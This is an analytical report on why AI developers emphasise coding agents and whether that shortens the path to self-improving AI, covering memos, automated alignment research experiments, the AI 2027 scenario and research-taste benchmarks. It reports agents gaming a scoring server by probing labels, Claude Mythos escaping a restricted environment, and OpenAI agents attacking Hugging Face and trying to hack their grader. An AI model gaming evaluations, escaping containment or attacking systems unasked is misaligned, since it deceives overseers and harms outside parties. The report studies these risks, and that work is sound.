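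The second memo dates from April 2026, when Google was forming its coding strike team. TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* quotes it from a report by The Information. Brin wrote that to win "the final sprint", Google had to "turn our models into primary developers". The Information described the end goal as "AI takeoff", a phrase that does not appear in the sentences it quoted from Brin. Its reporters explained that a strong coding agent, together with AI that can solve mathematical problems and run experiments, could one day do much of the work of AI researchers. According to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, Brin also pressed employees to treat internal agents as mandatory for multi-step tasks.

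In the first memo, Google's AI makes its programmers faster, and in the second, the models are meant to do most of the programming. The published fragments of both memos are about winning a race and don't include scientific benefits or safety as reasons.

### Anthropic's hopes and fears

Before Anthropic had a coding agent on the market, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Anthropic returned to this essay in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company expects that the skills of a system able to automate AI research would carry over to other sciences, so recursive self-improvement could deliver many of the benefits Amodei described, some of them quickly.

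Much of the June essay is about risks. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic worries that such faults could grow as models build their successors, until people lose control. Amodei also backed a joint statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, has republished the statement.

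Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does the bulk of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. It does not call recursive self-improvement inevitable or name a date for it. It would welcome an effective slowdown, but fears that if it stopped alone, "the least cautious actors" would catch up. So its argument is mostly for continuing to compete, and much less for recursive self-improvement as good in itself.

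### The reasons they give

Faster science is the most attractive of these reasons, but Anthropic itself points out its limits. More intelligence cannot shorten the decades it takes to observe a drug's long-term effects. Mathematics and software don't have this delay, so they could benefit sooner than medicine. Automating AI research is also an indirect route to scientific progress. A company that mainly wanted new medicines could use its current models to look for them, yet OpenAI halted its science program in 2026 while it was expanding Codex. OpenAI could answer that a better model later will help every science at once, which is a reasonable but uncertain prediction.

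OpenAI also argues that automated research can lower the cost of advanced AI, so that people worldwide benefit. It may well do so, but a company selling AI would want lower costs anyway, so this argument doesn't show whether the motive is public-spirited or commercial.

The argument about less careful rivals has a different weakness because every developer can use it. Two companies could each believe they are the more careful one, speed up to keep the other from getting ahead, and both end up going faster than either thinks wise. The argument works only if the company making it is right about its rivals and uses its lead to make the world safer.

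Developers usually justify automating their research by pointing to automated safety research. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki goes further and calls the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is less circular if somebody else will build the dangerous systems regardless, but even then it is a weak reason to be the first to build them.

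### Nine agents and a safety problem

Researchers can already test whether agents do useful safety research. The best-known attempt, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, and in some areas they will not be able to give those systems correct answers to learn from. In the experiment, a small model takes the people's place as teacher. It labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels and end up better than its teacher.

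In the main task, the models looked at two chatbot replies and predicted which was better. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy when trained only on the teacher's labels. With invented figures of 60 percent for w and 80 percent for c, a strong model that reached 64.6 percent would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4 percent would score 0.97.

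Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own isolated workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. They could share findings on a forum, store code for one another, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

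Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. This scored 0.68, almost three times the human result. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The comparison favored the agents, though. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in a total of 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in effect let them practice on the final test. The best score from many attempts will partly reflect luck.

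New data is a fairer test of the agents' methods. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their simple setup was partly responsible.

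The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and instructed the strong model to pick it, bypassing the teacher. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct label. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

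A follow-up in August addressed some of these weaknesses. Anthropic had Claude devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is better evidence of practical use than the failed transfer in April.

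The follow-up's human comparison needs the same care as the first. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average and six experienced researchers closed 20 percent, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Claude also made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and a single try. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the follow-up, reports that starting the agents from human-written ideas did not improve their results, so the human researchers may have had less to add than one would expect.

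### Why safety research is harder to check

All of this work was measured by a score. Anthropic chose the April problem partly for that reason, and wrote that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, bases its objection on this difference. Somebody trying to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, change something and repeat. A safety researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely test this directly. The researcher has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they reveal about what the powerful model would do.

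People are bad at some of these judgments, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. Adding more studies may not help much, because agents that are copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. All three would miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they shared one blind spot. A company that wrongly assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

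Scientists in other fields have held mistaken views for decades and then corrected them. Physicists, for example, believed that an invisible medium carried light until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety researchers can rely on the same kind of correction, because they might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous model.

A reasonable reply is that much safety research has clear measures. Wen and colleagues want to hand those problems to agents so that people have more time for the vague ones. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents for work without a clear score. The August results make handing over the measurable problems look realistic, but they cannot show whether good scores on these tests mean good behavior in a much more powerful model.

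Agents could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. Suppose that 80 percent of capability research and 50 percent of safety research can be clearly measured, and that agents do the measurable part four times as fast. If the rest goes no faster than before, capability research speeds up 2.5 times overall and safety research only 1.6 times. The shares are invented, but safety research will gain less whenever less of its work is measurable. A developer could compensate by giving safety a larger share of its people and chips. The safety argument supports that choice much more strongly than it supports speeding up all research at once.

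### Which motive leads

A developer interested only in profit would still build coding agents, because companies pay well for them. It would expand into spreadsheets and presentations as its customers wanted them, and automate its own research only as far as that cut costs or kept its products ahead of competitors'. A developer interested only in automating AI research would build coding agents for its own staff first. It would train models on its private code even if it could never sell those models, and would make presentation tools only to help pay for chips.

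None of the three companies fits either description. Codex grew partly out of a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, which is what a research-driven company would build. In October 2025 The Information reported that the automated researcher was one reason for OpenAI's heavy emphasis on coding. But OpenAI then spent months fixing the product for outside programmers. Anthropic sells its models to companies whose code editors compete with Claude Code, and has applied the same technology to office work.

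Google's internal-only coding models are consistent with the research motive, though Google would have kept them in-house anyway because their training data contained trade secrets. But when Google widened the strike team's job in July 2026, it aimed to catch up in what The Information called "the most lucrative AI applications". CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* reported that the leadership changes in August gave more power to executives who focus on commercialization. Brin's memos may accurately describe Google's long-term goal, but in mid-2026 the company was prioritizing revenue.

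The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every serious competitor is trying to automate a single job, AI research and development. In his view, automating anything else makes sense for now only as a way to raise capital or earn money, and coding agents came first because they do what AI researchers need. He expected public models to lag for a year or two at work unrelated to AI research.

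Paleka's exception for earning money covers the companies' move into office work in 2026, which would otherwise look like evidence against the theory. An exception that wide makes the theory hard to refute. The success of coding agents may also have partly prompted the interest in automating research, rather than the reverse. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the enthusiasm for long-running research systems came largely from that success. Fast Company, like Paleka, suggests that revenue may not be the main motive, but it cites no document or executive in support.

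A more cynical reading is that talk of self-improving AI is aimed at investors. OpenAI announced its two deadlines in the same week as a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise capital, as Shah (2025) notes in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. When the company published two pieces about RSI on one day in September 2026, with a stock market listing expected, Willison (2026) suggested that RSI was its "new AGI". The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that loses money has a strong incentive to make big promises.

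It does not explain enough, however. Brin was writing to employees, and OpenAI's engineers were building an agent for their own researchers months before Altman announced any deadline. The September post also included news likely to worry investors, such as a pause in some training after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A simpler explanation is that the people running these companies believe most of what they say about automating research, even if their warnings can also advertise how powerful their products are.

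OpenAI probably had the research aim in mind from the start of Codex. Customers have had more influence on what all three companies have built since, though for most of that time the two motives have led to the same agent. The motives would conflict if a company had to choose between serving paying customers and running its own research agents on the same chips. Outsiders would learn a lot from that choice, but in 2025 Paleka found no public studies of AI progress at the level of a whole laboratory, where such decisions are made.

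## The critics' case that the emphasis shortens the path to self-improving AI

Hardly anyone objects to a coding agent that fixes a customer's export button. The critics worry about what the same skill does inside the companies that train it. No single writer sets out the argument in quite this form, but pieced together from several of them it has four premises:

1. Developers choose which skills to train hardest, and they have chosen coding and AI research.
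2. Coding is an input to AI research, so better coding agents speed up progress in every other ability.
3. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and less time for governments and other institutions to adapt.
4. The gains appear first inside the companies, where outsiders cannot see them.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, developers are shortening the path to recursive self-improvement by choice. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to think a shorter path is more dangerous.

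### OpenBrain and its agents

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that imagines month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the group's forecasts into a narrative. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research because it wants to beat a Chinese rival and its American competitors. By late 2025 it has Agent-1, which is good at many things but exceptionally good at helping with AI research. A note in the story explains that the company deliberately prioritizes these skills, has a large codebase of its own to use as training data, and can check code automatically.

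In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses AI to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026 than it could without AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so overall progress is 25 percent faster (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25). In January 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-2 model triples the pace of algorithmic work, which doubles the overall pace. Anthropic may have reached that overall pace sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports that her colleagues found Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months.

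In the story, Agent-3 has automated coding by March 2027. OpenBrain runs enough copies to match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programming has diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit progress. OpenBrain therefore uses the copies to build training exercises for skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as research taste, and this turns a lead in coding into a lead in everything else.

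AI 2027 is a story, so it cannot show that any of the premises is true, and it describes much of its own content as guesswork. It also underestimated how much customers would spend. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion in all of 2026, whereas Anthropic took in $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of that year alone. The more customers will pay for coding agents, the less the development of those agents depends on anyone wanting to automate research.

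### Whether developers have a choice

One objection to premise 1 is that if customers want coding agents this much, somebody will build them whatever any one developer decides. The objection has support beyond the sales figures. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) placed DeepSeek close to Claude Opus 4.7 on coding benchmarks, at a far lower price. So if a leading developer had given up coding, its customers might have had to wait half a year for an equally good agent from another company.

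The objection refutes the claim that one company could have prevented coding agents, but it is weaker against premise 1, which is about emphasis. Customers pay for help with their own software. They did not ask OpenAI to build an agent for its own researchers, which is partly how Codex began, and they cannot use the models that Google trains on its private code. Demand explains why coding agents exist, but each developer decides how much of its own computing power those agents use for AI research.

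Another objection to premise 1 is that coding ability comes with general ability, so nobody can train a very capable model that is a poor programmer. This is partly right, since a model that reasons better will usually also write better code. But OpenAI and Google each had strong general models that lagged in practical programming before the company put special effort into it, which counts against the strong version of the objection. Developers seem to get some coding skill by improving general ability, but have to work specifically on the rest.

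Even if the objection were entirely right, it would not help developers much. Every improvement in general ability would then speed up AI research, so the critics would have a case against frontier development as a whole.

### From coding to every other ability

Premise 2 relies on the fact that much AI research is software work, a point the policy writer Dean Ball also makes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. The small gains add up, and Ball cites Amodei's estimate that improved methods let a developer get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year.

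A more efficient training method improves all of the next model's abilities, including chemistry and persuasion as well as coding. Cotra describes overall ability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so helping researchers find better methods faster also speeds up overall progress. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast for the company's models to improve twice as fast.

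The size of the effect is uncertain. Ball doubts that ten times as many researchers would find ten times as many improvements, because people may already have found most of the practical ones. Automated researchers might double the yearly gain or increase it by only a fifth.

A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts points out that everyone agrees fully automating research takes more than coding skill. People who expect full automation soon think either that coding skill will carry over well enough to the rest of the work, or that automated programmers will help build the missing skills, as they do at OpenBrain. Coding agents can lead to full self-improvement only if one of these views is right.

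Premise 2 requires only that better coding agents speed up AI research to any real degree, and the developers themselves accept that they do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) already described code models that made AI researchers more productive as the beginning of a feedback loop.

### Less time to prepare

Suppose a legislature needs two years to write and pass a law on AI. If the pace of AI progress doubles and the legislature works no faster, its members have to anticipate what would once have been four years of progress.

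Tom Davidson, who studies this problem at the nonprofit Forethought Research, told Transformer that the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". People inside the companies have also questioned whether institutions can keep up. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

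Safety researchers have the same difficulty. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace with its models' abilities.

One reply to premise 3 is that agents can also do safety research, though they help least with the parts that are hardest to measure. Another is that extra time helps little until there are models worth studying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Testing them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

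That is a fair point about safety research in 2023, though legislatures could have used the time even if researchers could not. It does not justify the present pace, and Amodei does not claim that it does. In the same essay, he calls today's models an almost endless source of insight and argues that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Coding agents have sped up AI research mostly in the period when, by his account, time has become valuable.

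### What outsiders can see

Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how this could happen at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its managers know that safety researchers consider automated AI research dangerous, and they use the danger as a reason to tell the public less. Because the company's models are better at AI research than at anything else, people who see only the released products take longer and longer to learn how capable the newest models are. By January 2027, OpenBrain has decided not to release its Agent-2 model. Only the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and the spies who have infiltrated the company know everything it can do.

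The usual reply to premise 4 is that competition forces companies to show their best work. Most of the researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 thought that developers' internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors pay for a visible technical lead. Ege Erdil, who cofounded a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Davidson replied that the incentive could change once internal systems were driving most of the research, because a company might then gain more by keeping them from its rivals.

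Events in 2026 partly support each view. In April, Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it announced the model and published an account of the model's capabilities. Anthropic later let METR examine confidential data on its research, and OpenAI has published figures on how its staff use coding agents. So outsiders know that powerful internal models exist and that researchers use them.

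They have much more trouble judging how large the effect is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when METR adds the unreleased models. Premise 4 is therefore right about the size of the gains, but calling the gains themselves secret would be an exaggeration.

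### Catastrophe, haste and secrecy

People who accept all four premises can still expect very different futures. Mowshowitz thinks that if full self-improvement comes as soon as a simple extrapolation suggests, within about a year, it would be "likely to cause everyone to die". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is nearly as pessimistic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

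Both depend on a further premise, that people will not learn to control superhuman AI in time. The case for that premise rests on the difficulty of alignment and has little to do with coding. Coding agents make the problem worse only by leaving less time to solve it.

Ball worries mainly about secrecy and urges policymakers to "keep the hysterics to a minimum". Ball considers it possible that automated research will make AI improve much faster while most of the public hardly notices. Companies could address much of this concern by disclosing more about their research. Disclosure would do less to address the concern of Davidson and Agüera y Arcas, who worry about speed, because seeing the acceleration would not help a legislature act faster.

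Some people have moved between these positions. Staff at the forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the timeline forecasts for *AI 2027* but thought the story far-fetched. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* moved the company's forecast for superhuman programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, but its author was scared by how much might be going on unseen.

### Harmless uses and the order of inventions

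These critics' arguments do not depend on anyone misusing a coding agent. Their reasoning fits an older idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. A 2019 version gives special weight to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, uses the terms "risk-reducing" and "risk-increasing" for the two kinds of technology.

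The idea is also relevant to the argument that demand would have produced coding agents anyway. Bostrom conceded that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought they could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks even this concedes too much. A lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential.

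In the critics' view, a skill that speeds up AI research increases risk if it brings dangerous systems forward by more than it brings forward the safeguards against them. Suppose a dangerous AI system is six years away and adequate safeguards are five years away. If agents then speed up capability research 2.5 times and safety research 1.6 times, the invented rates from the earlier example of measurable research, the dangerous system arrives after 2.4 years and the safeguards after about 3.1. The safeguards now come too late, even though safety research sped up and every job the agents did may have been harmless, such as repairing a training script or cleaning a dataset.

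Deciding which technologies belong on which side is harder than the definitions suggest. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it feels safe from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, but finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for defense. A developer can make a similar claim about coding agents, and the best evidence for it comes from computer security.

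### Hacking and repair

In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to program and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because models were improving quickly at coding.

Claude Mythos Preview provided evidence of this in April 2026. FutureSearch reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's testers attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

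An agent that finds a flaw can also help repair it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a defensive program whose partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Logan Graham, who led the testers, estimated that competitors could develop similar abilities in six to eighteen months, which would give defenders about that long to repair flaws before others could find them.

The security reply is an objection to the claim that coding skill increases risk. It also weakens premise 3 a little, because institutions with sturdier software can cope with faster change. The reply partly succeeds, since repairs to a widely used browser protect a great many people, and no other reply is supported by such a concrete benefit. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write the repairs and persuade everyone to install them. Defenders also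 had a head start only because Anthropic was ahead and chose not to release the model widely.

Better security also helps protect against AI agents themselves. When testers told Mythos to break out of a restricted environment, it combined four flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, which would be harder if networks were well defended.

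The reply does not affect premises 1, 2 and 4. Repairing browsers does not slow AI research or show outsiders how fast it is going. Security work and AI research require many of the same skills, but a developer can offer agents to security teams without using them to develop its next model.

### What Anthropic said in 2023

The critics have a particular grievance against Anthropic because it once said "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company gave this in March 2023 as its reason for generally not publishing research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic hoped to "differentially accelerate" safety work, a phrase close to Bostrom's wording.

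Some people understood the policy to go further. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front in capabilities but "not at the actual front of the pack", so as not to hasten a race. The commenter already doubted that the release of Claude was consistent with this. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common benchmarks. By 2026 Anthropic's agents were writing most of the company's code, and its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

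The charge that the company broke a promise is weak. The 2023 sentence gives a reason for not publishing certain research and expresses a wish. In the same document, the company argues that safety researchers need access to frontier models and admits that this creates a difficult trade-off. The remark about the front of the pack is secondhand. Still, the company has moved a long way from that wish, and it cannot claim it was unaware of the feedback loop between code models and AI research, which it described in the same document.

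Anthropic's later explanation is that leading the field gives it influence over other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy the safety practices of a successful competitor. Amodei writes that this works better from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this tension, but has also given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

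The explanation accounts for the change, but it differs from the reason Anthropic gave in 2023. A company that needs powerful models to study can stay slightly behind the leader, whereas one that wants its rivals to copy it has a reason to lead. Leading the industry probably requires good coding agents, because customers pay so much for them. Setting an example for rivals is a weaker justification for using those agents to speed up Anthropic's own research, unless the company would otherwise lose its lead.

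Amodei also concedes the critics' main factual point, that the leading developer speeds up everyone else. The remaining question is whether Anthropic's influence has been worth the acceleration. Amodei's main example of that influence is that new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Outsiders have few ways to check how often this happens or how much it changes.

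## Whether skill at coding carries over to doing AI research

Coding agents can speed up AI research even if people still make all the important decisions. To do research without people, agents would also need research taste, and skeptics doubt that they would gain it by becoming skilled at coding.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that training with verifiable rewards has made models better at programming, but sees no reason to expect similar gains in the judgment that self-improvement would need. The essay quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Passing tests can serve as that signal for a program, but nobody has an equally good one for whether a research question was worth asking.

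Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model to settle on the same tasks, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Anthropic's nine agents did something similar in the weak-to-strong experiment when they had no starting suggestions. Salvaggio's main evidence is a test that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected the resulting papers.

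If the skeptics are right, agents should do well when somebody gives them a goal and an automatic score, and do worse as the goal gets vaguer and the score disappears. Tests from 2026 cover most of that range.

### Improving a score

Early tests of research ability came with a set goal and a way to score the result. RE-Bench (2024), one of many that Kirgis and colleagues list, gave agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems to solve under time limits. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that models did this about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

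Anthropic runs a harder test of the same kind on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

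Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup of real training, since it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. Comparing Claude with a person working on the same code is more informative, and Claude is far ahead. But the test measures only how well Claude carries out an optimization. It does not assess whether the small model was worth training, and a faster program does not make the trained model better.

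In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, used a program called autoresearch to let an agent improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent could edit the 630 lines of code, run a short experiment, keep the change if it helped, and try again. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. Karpathy wrote that every frontier laboratory would do the same with its own models, and that getting there was "just engineering".

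Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, older programs that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those programs were far weaker, because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared agents directly with older tuning programs and gave the critics some support. It used autoresearch to tune hyperparameters, the settings that people normally fix before training starts, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. When every method had to choose from the same fixed set of options, the older programs consistently beat the agents, which had trouble keeping track of what earlier trials had shown. A hybrid that gave a language model an older program's running statistics did best, even when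 the model was very small. So if agents have an advantage, it has to come from making changes outside a fixed set of options.

### Changing how a model learns

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of that sort. They collected ten research projects, each with its own method of training or modifying a model, and gave agents four hours on one powerful chip to improve each method. The agents could check their ideas against a quick, approximate measure. The researchers then ran the finished code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the result with a test the agents could not use.

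The ten projects have different measures of success, so the researchers put them all on one scale. For a submission that beats the original method, the score is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × d

where d is the share of the distance from the original result to a perfect one that the submission closed. A score of 0.1 therefore means no improvement. In one project, which removes parts of a language model to make it smaller, the original method left the model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. One submission brought it down to 16.2. Chi and colleagues measure the distance in logarithms, which makes d equal to 0.30 and the score 0.37.

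Most submissions did much worse. The average score for six AI systems was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of the attempts made the project worse. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as by lengthening it or adjusting hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the quantity it was trained to minimize or the examples it learned from. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

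A few of the 122 were resourceful. In a project that used trial and error to teach a model to solve puzzles, some agents achieved a perfect score by generating large numbers of puzzles, working out the best move at every step and training the model to imitate those moves.

Agents also attempted such changes more often when they had more time to reason. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 64 percent at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. This weighs against the strongest skeptical view, because it suggests that part of the problem is how the agents approach the task rather than a fixed limit on what they can do. But stronger systems also attempted these changes more often, so the higher scores may partly reflect the systems' greater ability rather than the choice of what to change.

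The low averages are weaker evidence than they seem of how agents compare with people, because Chi and colleagues did not have human experts attempt the tasks. A perfect score on one project would require getting a very small model to solve every problem in a hard programming test, which probably no human researcher could do in four hours either. Chi and colleagues also chose the ten projects themselves, so the benchmark covers designing training methods but not deciding which method is worth the effort.

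### Experts and models with the same budget

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 human experts from organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their test separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two roles. A "Researcher", who may be a person or a model, reads the problem, describes an experiment, studies the result and decides what to try next. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each Researcher gets 40 hours on one chip for each of eight problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile instructions.

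The main measure is how much computing time each Researcher needs to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt at each problem, which makes the comparison harder for the models.

Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead, with a multiplier of 2.3. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

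A model beat the experts by designing experiments and learning from the results, without writing any code. This is the best evidence against skeptics who think models can only carry out instructions, because those skills are a large part of what researchers mean by taste.

Models are reaching the experts' scores much sooner, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. They were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

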